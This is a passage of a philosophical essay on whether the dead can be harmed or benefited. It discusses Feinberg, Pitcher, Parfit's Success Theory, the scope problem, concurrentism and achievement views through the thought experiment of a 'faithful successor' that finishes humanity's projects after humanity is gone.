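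Scarre's explanation is that the two stories draw attention to different parts of well-being. Priam's story is about whether his achievements would last, and Vin Gough's is about how wretched he felt. If we change the characters, our reactions change too. A pleasure-loving Priam who did not care what happened to Troy after his death would lose nothing when it fell, while a confident Vin Gough who painted for posterity would gain something from being admired after his death. If this is right, later success may also have been good for the original Vin Gough, but not nearly good enough to make up for a life of misery. The explanation also suggests that a faithful successor would most benefit people who had devoted their lives to work that others would have to finish.

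### Harm that comes too early

Waluchow thought Feinberg's account had such serious difficulties that we must either find another theory or agree that death rules out harm. One difficulty concerns harms to the living. Suppose a farmer wants his barn to stand for the rest of his life, but it will burn down in ten years. If an interest that will fail harms its owner from the time he acquires it, the farmer is already worse off. Waluchow doubted that Feinberg could avoid this by restricting the account to posthumous harms, because it is hard to explain why only those harms would precede the events that produce them.

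Pitcher's own examples are hard to reconcile. He said that a son's death harms a father who is away as soon as it occurs, but also that Berkeley suffered the misfortune of his son William's early death before it happened.

Ott illustrates the point with identical twins, Mrs White and Mrs Black, born in 1960 and equally healthy. In 2015 Mrs White has a gardening accident that leaves her paralysed. Ott argues that if the future accident already harms her in 1960, then she is worse off than her sister that year, although nothing distinguishes the two babies. He regards this as a reductio ad absurdum.

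A defender can make it less absurd. Most of what is bad about Mrs White's paralysis is what she will feel and be unable to do after 2015, and the defender need not date that to 1960. Feinberg's harm also doesn't start at birth, since a newborn has no interest yet in walking at 55. Only the frustration of Mrs White's later desire to keep walking would harm her before the accident, and only from when she formed that desire. Even so, two young women with the same health, friends and prospects would differ slightly in how well off they were because of an accident decades later. Philosophers who find this incredible have proposed other accounts of when a frustrated desire is bad for someone, though some of these rule out posthumous harm.

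The linguist's case resembles that of Ott's twins. She lives the same days in both endings, and the only difference comes after her death. To prefer one ending for her sake, we need to know only whether her life as a whole went better in it, not which of her days were better. Nobody doubts that Mrs White's life as a whole is worse than her sister's, even while the two are indistinguishable as babies. The antemortem view's answer to when the harm occurs is awkward, which counts against it, but having no victim at all is a bigger problem.

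Hauskeller objects that, on this view, a life would never be complete. He imagines writing a masterpiece that somebody destroys soon after his death. His life, which had seemed good, turns out to have been bad. Two hundred years later someone discovers a copy and he becomes famous, so his life was good after all, until the world forgets him again. Feinberg would answer that the life's value depends on the whole course of events and does not change, though people revise their opinion of it as they learn more. A defender of the antemortem view still has to accept that something that happens in a million years could bear on how well Hauskeller lived, provided his desires extended that far, and Hauskeller would dislike this result.

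He also questions the step from wrongs to harms. He suggests that wronging someone is like remembering her, which we can do when she no longer exists, whereas harming her is like kicking her, which requires her to exist. Taylor goes further and denies that we wrong the dead at all. On Taylor's view, breaking a deathbed promise may be wrong, and the wrong may concern the dead man, but he is not its victim. Scarre replies that a person who forges a will to steal a fortune seems to have wronged the man who wrote it. If so, the missing subject is a problem for wrongs as well as harms, and Pitcher's answer can be given for both.

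### Looking for someone after death

Other philosophers accept that the harm comes after death and look for someone or something to bear it then. Sperling proposed an immaterial "Human Subject", and Belliotti proposed the person's life, in the sense of a biography. If Zed's relatives bury him, the burial is part of his life story even though he is dead. However, Belliotti concluded that events after a person's death can lower the value of their life without harming them. On his view, a faithful successor could give the linguist's life story a better ending without benefiting her.

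Frugé, in *Permanent Value*, defends the boldest version. He wants to avoid the conclusion that once we are dead it is, for us, as if we had never lived. He compares well-being to savings. A woman deposits dollar bills in a machine and never sees them again, but her balance remains. Similarly, a pleasure or an achievement can be over while its value remains part of how well she has done. But a balance needs an account holder, and a corpse can't be one because it decays. Frugé tentatively suggests that the holder is the person as an abstract object, without thoughts or feelings.

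Frugé's best argument comes from a story about Anima, who devotes a lifetime to saving species from extinction. After an accident, doctors freeze Anima for a thousand years. Before, during and after this period, people who dislike Anima deliberately wipe out species. Frugé finds it odd to say that this harms Anima before the freezing and after the thaw, but not in between. He then imagines a machine that scatters Anima's atoms and reassembles them a thousand years later, so that Anima has no capacity for life in the meantime. It still seems to him that the extinctions harm Anima throughout. He says that if the machine breaks down just before reassembling Anima, this doesn't change what was true while the atoms were scattered.

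The antemortem view can explain most of this without an abstract Anima. An extinction during the thousand years defeats a desire that Anima had before the accident, so it can make Anima worse off at that earlier time. If Anima returns and still cares about the species, the extinction can also make Anima worse off after the return. The view rules out harm during the gap itself, but Frugé's intuition that there is such harm seems weaker than the intuition that wiping out the species is bad for Anima at some time.

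Frugé's proposal would change the comparison between the two endings. Billions of abstract people would exist after the extinction in both, and the faithful successor would make them better off as it fulfilled their wishes. But someone who denies that the successor has well-being because it is not conscious could hardly grant well-being to abstract people, who are not conscious either.

Harriet Baber avoids these entities by rejecting the existence requirement. On her view, events can be bad for a person after her death even though neither she nor any substitute exists then. Heathwood reports that Frugé now prefers this position. In *Value After Death*, Frugé (2022) argues that some of our most central practices make sense only if the dead can have well-being. Baber's view has the advantage of simplicity, but it gives up a requirement that most people find obvious and that the antemortem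 view lets them keep.

### Levenbook's case without desires

The antemortem view, as Pitcher and Feinberg defended it, depends on what the dead person wanted. In *Welfare and Harm After Death*, Levenbook (2013) defends the possibility of posthumous harm on a different basis. She compares a case in which the victim is certainly alive with one in which the victim is not, to challenge the assumption that nothing that happens after a person's death can reduce their welfare.

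As Heathwood describes it, Levenbook's argument starts with a woman who is sexually abused while in a coma. Levenbook holds that this degrades the woman, and that being degraded is bad for her in itself. She then argues that abusing a corpse in the same way degrades the person whose corpse it is. That person would suffer this harm even if she had never thought about what might happen to her body.

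Levenbook supports the argument with a claim about rights. A living person's right divides other people's conduct into conduct that respects it and conduct that violates it. Unless something morally cancels the right, she argues, this division still applies to what people do after the person dies. So whether someone violated a person's right can depend on events after that person's death, and Levenbook thinks the same is true of some conditions that affect welfare. She admits that her case is incomplete, because it establishes only what many people regard as a necessary condition for harm.

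Levenbook takes no position on when the harm occurs. Heathwood replies that this is a fair question, and a harder one for her than for Pitcher, because a desire theorist can date the harm to the time when the person had the desire. If the woman never had a desire about her corpse, there is no such time. Heathwood also mentions a general doubt about goods and bads that do not depend on a person's attitudes. Peter Railton argued that what is good for someone must be something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. But nearly any rational and aware person would be appalled by the abuse of her own body, so Levenbook's example seems to survive this kind of test.

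Her account offers less support for the faithful successor than it might seem, because it mainly concerns what agents do to the dead, and the plain ending leaves no agents to degrade a corpse or ignore a right. If a machine's conduct can degrade someone at all, a careless successor could make the ending worse than the plain one. A successor that treated the dead with perfect respect would avoid these harms, but so would the plain ending. To rank the faithful successor higher on this basis, one would have to add that receiving respect after death is good for a person, not only that degradation is bad for her.

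### How the antemortem view applies to the two endings

Suppose the antemortem view is correct and the linguist's wish for a complete dictionary is the kind of wish that matters. She lives, works and dies in the same way whether or not a successor later completes the dictionary. But if one does, she was working on a dictionary that would be completed, and her life went better than it would have otherwise, although neither she nor anyone who knew her could have known this.

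If the faithful successor is going to finish the dictionary, she was better off, in Feinberg's sense, from the time she began to care about it. Writing the last entry determines which of the two lives she had, but it does not improve her life retroactively.

It also follows that only people who have already lived could benefit from the successor's work. A conscious civilization would add lives of its own, which might be good or bad for those who lived them. But even if the faithful successor tended graves for a million years, nobody would be better off at any time during that period.

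Scarre makes a similar point about the dodo. Sailors ate the last dodos on Mauritius about three centuries ago. That may have been bad for dodos, but it does not follow that there are unfortunate dodos now. If the extinction harmed any of them, Scarre suggests, it harmed the birds that once lived, perhaps especially the last doomed generations. On the antemortem view, the same would be true of people whose work nobody finished. The linguist's loss would belong to the years she spent compiling the dictionary, not to the time afterwards.

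## From 1984: Parfit's Success Theory and which wishes bear on a life

The antemortem view explains when a fulfilled wish could benefit a dead person, but not which wishes have this effect. The linguist spent her life on her dictionary, so she plausibly has a stake in it. People also want things that have little to do with their own lives, such as the end of a distant war. If fulfilling wishes like that doesn't benefit the people who have them, a faithful successor could fulfil many human wishes and hardly benefit anyone.

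Parfit discussed the question in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, published the same year as Pitcher's essay. He did not settle on a theory of well-being there, but most later attempts to decide which wishes matter start from his examples.

### The stranger who recovers

On the simplest desire theory, which Parfit called the Unrestricted Theory, fulfilling any of a person's desires makes that person's life go better. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a disease that everyone thinks is fatal. He feels sorry for the stranger and strongly wants him to recover. The stranger does recover, but they never meet again and Parfit never hears about it. On the Unrestricted Theory, the recovery is good for Parfit. He found this implausible and rejected the theory.

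Parfit never hears of the recovery and has long since stopped thinking about the stranger, which might explain why the recovery does nothing for him. To rule this out, Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, supposes that the well-wisher keeps hoping for years and hears the news as soon as the stranger recovers. He will be pleased, but it still seems wrong to say that he is better off simply because his wish came true. The trouble is that the wish is about somebody else's life. Philosophers call this the scope problem.

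A desire theorist can accept the implication, and Barrett notes that Mark Lukas has done so. The faithful successor would then benefit everyone who ever wanted something it brings about, though idle wishes would count for less than strong ones. Most philosophers find this too hard to believe and look for a principled way to exclude some desires.

### Desires about one's own life

Parfit's own solution was the Success Theory, which counts only desires about the person's own life. He compared it with a form of hedonism that counts only preferences about what a person can detect in her own experience. The two theories differ on cases like Nagel's betrayed man, who has lost nothing on the hedonist theory but is worse off on the Success Theory if he wanted his friends not to deceive him.

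It is hard to say which desires are about one's own life. Someone could want her life to be one in which all of her desires are fulfilled. If that counts as a desire about her life, the Success Theory has to count her desires about the stranger after all. Parfit replied by appealing to Cambridge changes. Something undergoes a Cambridge change whenever there is any change in what can truly be said about it. If Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, that is a real change in Parfit. It also becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but this is only a Cambridge change, and nothing has happened to Confucius. Parfit thought that the desire to have all of one's desires fulfilled is about one's life only in this weak sense.

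Parfit then described two exiles who will never hear from their children again. One wants his children's lives to go well, and an avalanche kills one of them. On the Success Theory, this does not make the exile's own life go worse, because his wish is about his children. Parfit held that rephrasing it as a wish to live the life of someone whose children do well only disguises it as a wish about himself. The other exile tried to give his children a good start, with the right education and good habits. One child turns out to be unemployable because of that education, another has a mental breakdown and a third becomes a petty thief, and these failures are partly the result of his mistakes. He strongly wanted to be a successful parent, so on the Success Theory his failure as a parent is bad for him even though he never finds out.

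Many readers will think that the father who loses a child in an avalanche has suffered the greater misfortune. Pitcher and Feinberg would have counted the death as a misfortune for him. Parfit can agree that the death is terrible and that the father would be devastated to learn of it. He denies only that the death makes the father's life go worse for him if the father never learns of it.

The comparison with Confucius does not explain the difference between the exiles. In both cases, what goes wrong at home changes which statements about the man are true, but not his body or mind. The difference is that one man's children fail partly because of how he raised them, so their later lives determine whether he succeeded at something he tried to do. The avalanche has no such connection with anything the other man did. But this can't be all Parfit meant by a desire about one's own life, because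 he also counted the desire not to be deceived, which concerns how other people treat the person.

### From ignorance to death

Parfit next supposed that the unsuccessful parent's children come to grief only after he is dead. Some Success Theorists would ignore this, on the ground that the desires of the dead do not count. Parfit gave them an argument in three steps:

1. The failure of the exile's children is bad for him even though he never knows about it.
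2. If someone had asked him whether he wanted it to be true, even after his death, that he had been a successful parent, he would have said yes. The desire is the same whether its fulfilment comes before or after he dies.
3. All that his death does is ensure that he will never know. If his ignorance makes no difference, his death makes none.

The third step needs more support, because death also ends the exile's existence and his desire. The antemortem view addresses the end of his existence, but the end of his desire needs a separate answer, and Parfit had doubts about how much past desires matter.

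The argument does show that Success Theorists cannot exclude the dead merely because they never hear the news. Anyone who thinks the living exile is worse off needs some other reason to say the dead one is not.

### A mathematician, a postman and a stargazer

A mathematician states a conjecture at thirty, proves special cases of it for the rest of her career, and dies hoping that somebody will complete the proof. A postman reads about the conjecture in a newspaper and hopes that somebody will prove it. A stargazer wants humanity to explore the galaxy, and thinks and talks about it more than anything else, but never does anything to bring it about. Humanity then dies out, and a faithful successor proves the conjecture and sends probes to thousands of stars. Humanity can no longer explore, so suppose that the stargazer would have been content for machines that people built to go instead.

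On the Success Theory, the postman gains nothing, because his hope is about mathematics. The stargazer's hope is about the future of her species. She could say that she wanted to belong to a species that reaches the stars, but the exile could say something similar about his children, and Parfit's answer would be the same.

The mathematician may have three wishes that are easy to confuse. She may want to have been right. That wish is about her, but the successor cannot help with it, because the conjecture is true or false whoever survives. She may want there to be a proof, by anyone and by any method, but that is the postman's wish held more strongly. Or she may want her work to have led to a proof. This wish is about her own life, and it comes true only if something continues the work after she dies. A Success Theorist should count only this third wish as giving her a stake in which ending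 occurs.

Desire theories face a difficulty when your preferences would depend on what you chose. In Parfit's example, if you stay at home to read *King Lear* you will be glad you stayed, and if you go to the party you will be glad you went. He concluded that we should consider the preferences you would have in each case and how strong they would be. This difficulty does not arise here, because people have exactly the same desires in the plain ending and the ending with the faithful successor.

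### Summative and global versions

A Success Theorist must also combine a person's many desires into a verdict about her life. A *summative* version gives each fulfilled desire a positive value and each unfulfilled desire a negative one, with larger values for stronger desires, and adds them up. A *global* version counts only desires about her whole life, or about some part of it viewed as a whole.

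Parfit preferred global versions because of a case about a drug. He offers to inject you with it, and from then on you will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it becomes very painful if it goes unfulfilled for an hour. He will give you all the drug you need. The injections themselves are neither pleasant nor painful, and they don't affect the rest of your life. You would rather not become an addict, but this preference may be weaker than each morning's craving. If so, a summative theorist must say that Parfit improves your life by addicting you, since thousands of strong, fulfilled desires outweigh one frustrated preference. On a global version, only your preference not to be an addict counts, so the injections make your life worse.

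Parfit considered the simpler repair of ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. But someone in agony wants it to stop and would prefer not to have that desire, so the repair would imply that great pain is not bad for her.

In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, Heathwood (2020) doubts that the drug case is possible. Parfit held that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. If you badly want the injection, know you are getting it and still want it as it happens, you enjoy it on Parfit's own account. The habit would then resemble a love of morning coffee, which is harmless as long as the supply lasts. Heathwood adds that the word "addiction" probably distorts our judgement, because psychologists apply it to habits that cause distress or serious trouble, and this one causes neither.

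Heathwood also finds Parfit's definition of a global desire obscure. As a young man Parfit hoped to become a philosopher. Few desires are bigger, but that desire was not about his whole life. If a desire about part of a life also counts as global when one considers that part as a whole, then the desire for this morning's injection seems to count too, since people think of an injection as a whole.

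The definition affects which of the dead a successor could benefit. If the mathematician wanted her life's work to come to something, her desire is about her life as a whole, just like the wish to have been a successful parent. A man's wish for his relatives to scatter his ashes at sea is not about his whole life or, strictly, any part of it, since his life is over by then. A global version might therefore exclude many of the most common wishes about what happens after death, including those about graves and funerals, but it would still include wishes about what a life amounted to.

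Parfit's other argument for global versions compared fifty superb years with an endless life that is barely worth living. On a summative version, each drab day adds a little value, so the endless life must eventually be better, but Parfit did not believe that it was. Heathwood replies with a series of lives, each twice as long as the one before and about 95 per cent as good in any given year. Each seems better than its predecessor, so if "better than" is transitive, a very long drab life is better than the short superb one. Together with the doubts about the drug, this reply makes the case for global versions look weaker than Parfit supposed. On a summative version, what happens to the ashes counts for something as long as the man's wish about them is about his own life. Heathwood thinks such wishes are about one's own life, since how relatives treat someone's remains is intuitively about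 that person.

### Why the problem remains open

Heathwood writes that the scope problem has "no received solution". Parfit's restriction seems to exclude too much. Many people want their team to win as strongly as they want most things for themselves, and supporting it is part of who they are. A win seems to be a good thing in their lives, but the Success Theory does not count the desire for it because that desire is not about their lives. A hedonist can count the fan's pleasure, and Heathwood sees no reason why a desire theorist should have to leave out the corresponding desire.

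The example supports the stargazer's case most strongly, because her hope for humanity runs through her whole life like a fan's hope for a team, unlike Parfit's passing sympathy for a stranger. In *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, Raibley (2013) holds that it is good for people to realize goals, activities and relationships with which they strongly and stably identify. On this kind of view, the depth of a commitment matters a good deal. But Raibley also holds that a life well lived has to be active and engaged, and the stargazer has only hoped.

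It is also unclear how much the case of the fan shows about the dead. A fan normally watches the match, celebrates with friends and remembers the season for years. If a lifelong supporter dies in August and his team wins the league the following May, some people will still feel that this is good for him, but less strongly than if he had been in the stadium. This suggests that much of a victory's value to a fan comes from his part in following it, and the stargazer has no part in anything that happens after humanity is gone.

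### Overvold's restriction

In 1980 Mark Overvold proposed a restriction on desire theories under which fulfilling a wish after a person's death would not benefit them. He wanted to account for self-sacrifice. If a woman's strongest desire is to help others even though doing so will harm her terribly, a theory that counts all her desires implies that helping them is best for her, so she sacrifices nothing. Overvold therefore counted only desires for things that can occur at a time only if the person exists at that time. Heathwood quotes his reason for excluding other desires, which is that it is hard to see how anything that happens "after one no longer exists can contribute to one's self-interest".

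The stranger can recover whether or not Parfit exists, so on Overvold's view the recovery does not benefit Parfit, as Parfit wanted. But Overvold's view also excludes every posthumous benefit. A proof of the conjecture can appear after the mathematician has died, so her wish for one counts for no more than the postman's. Her wish to find the proof herself does count, but in both endings she dies before she can fulfil it. If Overvold was right, the faithful successor cannot benefit anyone.

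Barrett points out that the restriction does not solve the problem that led Overvold to propose it. A soldier can do his duty only while he exists, so the restriction does not exclude his wish to do it. If that is what he most wants and he loses his legs doing it, Overvold's theory still implies that he has done what is best for himself. The restriction also seems to exclude some harms to the living. A good reputation does not require its owner to exist, so the restriction excludes a living woman's wish for one and implies that a libel she never hears about would not harm her. Someone who already rejects posthumous benefit may accept these results, but the restriction gives others little reason to reject it too.

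### Worthwhile objects

David Papineau's restriction, which Heathwood describes, excludes desires for things that are not worth wanting. It answers a different objection to desire theories. John Rawls imagined a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, and Gilbert Harman imagined people who set fire to a cat for fun. It is hard to believe that such people are better off for getting what they want. Papineau's restriction excludes these desires but keeps most wishes about what happens after death, since there is nothing foolish or wicked about wanting a cremation.

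Restricting the theory to wishes for things worth wanting does not settle which wishes bear on a person's life, because the stranger's recovery is worth wanting. The wishes of the mathematician, the postman and the stargazer also meet the restriction. At most, it reduces the number of wishes that the successor could usefully fulfil. Under it, if someone had wanted every asteroid arranged by mass, arranging them would not have benefited him.

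Parfit ended his appendix with the related suggestion that what is good for people may be both to have certain worthwhile things and to want them strongly, so that hedonists and objective list theorists each saw half of the truth. However, his examples were knowledge, rational activity, mutual love and the awareness of beauty, and a proof found after the mathematician's death gives her none of these. For the theory to apply to the dead, its list would need another good that someone could gain through events after death, and achievement is the obvious candidate.

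### For whose sake?

Barrett's own solution depends on for whose sake a person wants something, which other desire theorists have mostly overlooked. A father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own. He wants the same thing in either case, and may want it just as strongly. Barrett concludes that a desire involves four things: the person who has it, what she wants, how strongly she wants it and for whose sake. He proposes that something is good for a person to the extent that she wants it for her own sake. Parfit wanted the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so the recovery does not benefit Parfit. People often want a child's or partner's life to go well for their own sake as well as the loved one's, which is why the loved one's bad luck can also be bad for them.

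This gives a more natural account of the stargazer than the Success Theory does. She presumably wants humanity to reach the stars for humanity's sake, or for nobody's in particular, so she doesn't benefit if it does. The same is true of the postman. But it makes the mathematician's case depend on her motives. A proof benefits her if she wants it partly for her own sake, but not if she wants it purely for the sake of mathematics, even after forty years of work.

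That may seem perverse, because it makes the most selfless scholars the hardest to benefit. But a selfless person who gives up a great deal for a cause has made a real sacrifice, which would be hard to explain on a theory where the cause's success automatically made up for her loss.

The stargazer might insist that she does want the galaxy explored for her own sake. Barrett considers someone who says this about a stranger's recovery. If something makes sense of the wish, such as an immediate and powerful sense of kinship, he no longer finds it strange that the recovery benefits her. Otherwise, the wish is as bizarre as wanting to count grass, and belongs with worthless desires. Barrett designed his solution to work whether or not fulfilling the wishes of the dead benefits them, though he is inclined to think it does not.

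### Aims and achievements

Heathwood mentions another restriction, counting only aims. Parfit hoped that the stranger would recover but did nothing about it. A man who tells his relatives that he wants to be cremated has done something to bring it about, so cremation is one of his aims in the relevant sense.

The mathematician easily passes this test. The postman and the stargazer fail it as described, but they could pass with little effort if telling one's relatives is enough. Suppose people know that a faithful successor is coming and will carry out any wish they register with it. One evening the stargazer types "explore the galaxy" into a form. She has now done what the man did about his cremation, and her request has succeeded, but it is hard to believe that she has a greater stake in the galaxy than she had that morning. Either the man has a stake in his cremation because the body is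 *his*, or having an aim requires more than making a request.

Theories of achievement require more than the fulfilment of a desire. Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, describes the view that achieving one's goals can be good for a person over and above any good in the process or the result. A person has a goal, and not just a desire, only if they intend to bring something about through their own efforts. They achieve it only if those efforts are at least part of the reason it comes about. Portmore imagines someone who founds a company to get rich. The company goes bankrupt, and then a rich uncle dies and leaves him millions. He gets the wealth he wanted, but he hasn't achieved his goal because his efforts played no part in his getting it.

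So it matters how the successor proves the conjecture. If it builds on the mathematician's special cases, her efforts helped produce the proof, which can count as partly her achievement. If it ignores her papers and finds another route, her wish is fulfilled but her work played no part. To benefit her, the successor would have to continue her work, even if starting again were quicker.

Portmore distinguishes achievement from leaving a mark on the world. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin because mould contaminated his bacterial cultures, and although the discovery left an enormous mark, Portmore does not count it as an achievement. Learning Latin is an achievement, though it may leave no mark. If the mathematician had scribbled her conjecture in a margin and forgotten it, a later proof might give her a place in the history of mathematics, but it would not complete anything she had set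 out to do.

Philosophers who think that achievement benefits people disagree about which goals count. Portmore reports that Thomas Scanlon counts only rational goals, whereas Simon Keller counts any goal, whether or not it is worth achieving. For Keller, even the grass counter gains something by finishing a lawn. Philosophers also disagree about what makes an achievement more valuable. Keller thinks it is the amount of productive effort that goes into it. Portmore agrees that people have more at stake in goals they have invested more in, but he measures the investment by what they have personally given up. On either measure, the mathematician who worked on the conjecture for forty years has more to gain from a proof than a colleague who spent an afternoon on it.

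Steven Luper defends a similar view about meaning in life in *Giving Your Life Meaning* (The Philosophers' Magazine). On this view, a life gains meaning when the person achieves the aims to which she has freely devoted it, and this is good for her in itself, alongside pleasure and friendship. The aim need not be grand or admirable. Gathering data on a bacterium that lives only in the sewers of New York would count, although it would be an unwise choice. *The Achievementist View of Meaning in Life* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) calls the view highly subjectivist.

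The article also distinguishes aiming at a result from aiming at a pursuit. Someone who devotes her life to curing Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal genetic disorder, has failed if her work does not lead to a cure, however hard she tried. Someone who devotes her life to learning whatever she can about the disease can succeed without making any particular discovery. People with these different aims might look alike to a faithful successor. If the mathematician's aim was to spend her life thinking about a beautiful problem, she had achieved it by the time she died, and a proof would add nothing. A proof can benefit her only if she was trying to get the conjecture proved.

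Luper (2018), in *The moral standing of the dead*, argues that events after people die can, in some cases, advance or hinder their interests, and concludes that the dead have moral standing. One can therefore defend posthumous benefit without holding that the dead gain whenever something they wanted comes about.

### Hoping and contributing

The wishes of the postman and the stargazer fail nearly every test of scope. They are not about the wishers' own lives, the two do not want these things for their own sake, and nothing they did helped to bring them about. Only the Unrestricted Theory clearly counts these wishes, though the case of the fan gives some further support for counting the stargazer's. Wishing for something worthwhile does not help either of them, because such a wish can still have nothing to do with how well the wisher's life went.

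Hopes for the species, such as that human knowledge will keep growing or that human art will survive, are among the first things that come to mind when people imagine a successor carrying on after us. If the Success Theory or any of the narrower views is correct, fulfilling a bare hope of this kind does not benefit the person who had it, even if the hope was sincere.

The stargazer's case changes if she takes part. Suppose she turns down easier and better-paid work to spend thirty years designing an engine for interstellar probes. The successor builds her engine, and it carries the first probe to another star. She wanted her engine to work, which is a desire about her own life. Reaching the stars was one of her goals, and her efforts are part of the reason the probe arrives. If she also wanted this partly for her own sake, she passes every test except Overvold's.

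She did not need to start the project or work on it alone. *Giving Your Life Meaning* allows that meaning can come from freely joining a project that others began long ago, and Portmore requires only that a person's efforts be part of the cause. A cathedral mason qualifies for the same reasons. But a taxpayer whose money paid for the engineer's laboratory and who never thought about it does not, because reaching the stars was never one of his goals.

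Her stake also has limits. If her goal was a working engine, the first successful flight achieves it, and later probes do nothing more for her. If her goal was the exploration of the whole galaxy, later probes still count, but her share in the result shrinks as the successor replaces her engine with designs that owe nothing to her. If she wanted to see another star up close, no probe can fulfil that wish. *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* describes someone who hopes to live long enough to see Halley's Comet but is in a coma when it returns. The comet's return doesn't fulfil the wish, which was to see it.

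## From 1979 to 2024: wishes whose holder no longer has them

By the time a successor's probe carries the stargazer's engine to another star, she has been dead for centuries and no longer wants anything. In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt described a case that makes this look like a serious problem.

Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son had decided to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. He thought that anyone planning for the boy's lifetime well-being could ignore this wish, and he observed that people pay no attention to their own past desires either. If the son loses interest long before he turns fifty and spends the day at home, his old wish goes unfulfilled, but it is hard to believe this is bad for him.

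Brandt was not thinking about the dead, but Heathwood points out that when the time comes, you will no longer have any of your wishes about what happens after your death. If fulfilling a wish does nothing for a person who no longer has it, then finishing the dictionary does nothing for the linguist. The antemortem view explains who a later event can be good or bad for, but it does not remove this difficulty, because Brandt's son is alive at fifty and still seems to lose nothing.

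### Benefits only while the wish lasts

The simplest response is *concurrentism*, the view that fulfilment benefits a person only if she still has the desire when its object comes about. If you want dry weather for tomorrow's match, rain during the match is bad for you only if you still want it to be dry then. Brandt's son loses nothing because he no longer wants the ride. By the same reasoning, a man who wanted to be cremated loses nothing when his relatives bury him instead.

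Some reasons to accept concurrentism have nothing to do with death. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, describes Gary, who loves Japanese culture at 21 and joins a Japanese company in the hope of a posting there. By his late twenties he has lost interest, though he has nothing against the country. When he is thirty, the company sends him to Japan for two years. Living there may bring him friends or good food, but it does not seem good for him simply because he wanted it at 21.

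Choo nevertheless rejects concurrentism because of wishes about the past. In Choo's example, Helen sang karaoke at university without caring how well she sang. At fifty she takes up singing seriously and wants to have sung well back then. Choo thinks that if she did sing well, this is good for her at fifty, although her singing and her wish are thirty years apart. Choo admits that not everyone shares this intuition, and it does seem weaker than the one about Gary.

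A second argument compares time with space. A man in Singapore wants his wife, an astronaut on the moon, to be faithful. Desire theorists agree that an affair would be bad for him even though it happens far away, so, the argument goes, distance in time should not matter either. Ben Bradley replied that well-being has times but no places. We say that things are going well for us today, but not that we are benefiting here. Choo answers that *when* a person benefits is a different question from *whether* she can benefit from something remote. Choo is right, but a concurrentist can still say that the husband wants his wife to be faithful at the time of the affair, whereas the dead no longer want anything.

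Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, argues that simple concurrentism also gives the wrong value to fleeting and long-standing desires. Suppose a linguist works on a dictionary for forty years and loses interest the day before it is finished, while a neighbour starts wanting it finished that same day. Simple concurrentism implies that the neighbour benefits from its completion and the linguist does not.

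Forrester's *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* adds to concurrentism the requirement that the person be aware that her desire has come true. The dead meet neither condition. But the cases that make concurrentism attractive, Gary's and the roller coaster, are about people who lost interest in something while they were alive. If another explanation covers those cases, they give no reason to deny that the dead can benefit.

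### Wishes that depend on their own survival

We want many things only if we will still want them when the time comes. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit gives the example of wanting to swim when the moon rises, but only if you still want to swim then. If you no longer want to by moonrise, not swimming doesn't frustrate your earlier desire, because its condition was not met. Parfit thought many of the desires we expect to enjoy fulfilling are like this, because fulfilling them would give us no satisfaction once they were gone.

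Brandt's son may have wanted his ride only if he would still want it at fifty. Someone who thinks that death is the end cannot put this condition on her wishes about what happens after she dies. If she wants to be cremated, she wants it knowing that she will no longer want it when the time comes. So a desire theorist can say that she loses something if she is not cremated, while the son loses nothing if he misses his ride.

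This works only if wishes like the son's are always conditional. Heathwood supposes that the son, when asked at six whether he wanted the ride even if he no longer felt like it at fifty, had answered with a resounding yes. The theory then implies that staying at home is bad for him in one respect, though perhaps not overall. Heathwood finds even this implausible, and most people would probably agree.

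Parfit also gave a less childish example from his own life. From the age of 7 to 24 he wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted this whatever he might later want. He later lost the desire to write poems, though he thought no less of poetry. If the old desire still counted, he would have had a strong reason to write poems for the sake of his younger self. Parfit expected most people to find it hard to believe that he had such a reason.

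Parfit also imagined working for fifty years to save Venice from the sea. If a flood destroys Venice after his death, the Success Theory implies that his life went less well than people had thought, because his life's work was in vain. He thought one could defend or reject this verdict, but he found it hard to see why anyone would reject it except on hedonist grounds. Concurrentists have another reason to reject it, because Parfit no longer wants Venice saved when the flood comes.

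In another version, Parfit stops caring about Venice while he is still alive, because a new passion has replaced it. Saving the city, and being one of its saviours, had been his two strongest desires for fifty years, and he has only a few years left to live. If past desires count as much as present ones, and long-held desires count for more, then it would be worse for him to stop paying into the Venice fund, even though he will never care about Venice again. Parfit used this case against the theory that it is always irrational to do what is worse for oneself. It is also a problem for anyone who wants to count the wishes of the dead merely because they were strong and long-lasting.

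### Changing one's mind and dying

Parfit considered the reply that the man who gives up on Venice has changed his mind, while a man who dies wanting to save it has not. He thought it incomplete, because people often lose desires without changing their minds, if that means revising their view of what is worth wanting. His own interests had moved on from poetry, though he had not decided that it was worthless.

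Could Parfit's view of past desires be turned against the dead? In 2005 Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, examined an argument of this kind:

1. We have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about.
2. The dead no longer care about anything.
3. So it does not matter how events after our deaths affect our desires.

Luper suspected that many of Parfit's readers, including Vorobej in a 1998 article, thought Parfit was committed to something like this reasoning. Luper replied that the argument relies on an equivocation, and he also doubted Parfit's case for the first step.

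Such an argument could go wrong because "no longer care" can describe either someone who has turned to other things or someone who has died. Parfit's examples are all of people who turned to other things. The former poet still has an outlook, though writing poems has no place in it, whereas a dead poet has none. The argument also changes whose reasons are at issue. Parfit was asking whether a person has reason to fulfil his own past desires, and he remarked that he could not ask this about the dead, who cannot try to do anything. It is a further question whether other people, or a successor, have reason to fulfil the desires of the dead.

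A 2018 case from Dale Dorsey supports treating the dead differently. Albert, a physicist, spends decades trying to explain a puzzling observation and dies perhaps a year's work from the answer. His former student Joan finishes the job with the tools he built and says she did it for his sake. Dorsey concluded that her act is a kindness to Albert. If Albert had instead lost interest in physics ten years before he died and devoted himself to his garden, finishing his old project would seem much less like a favour to him, even if he had once wanted the answer just as strongly.

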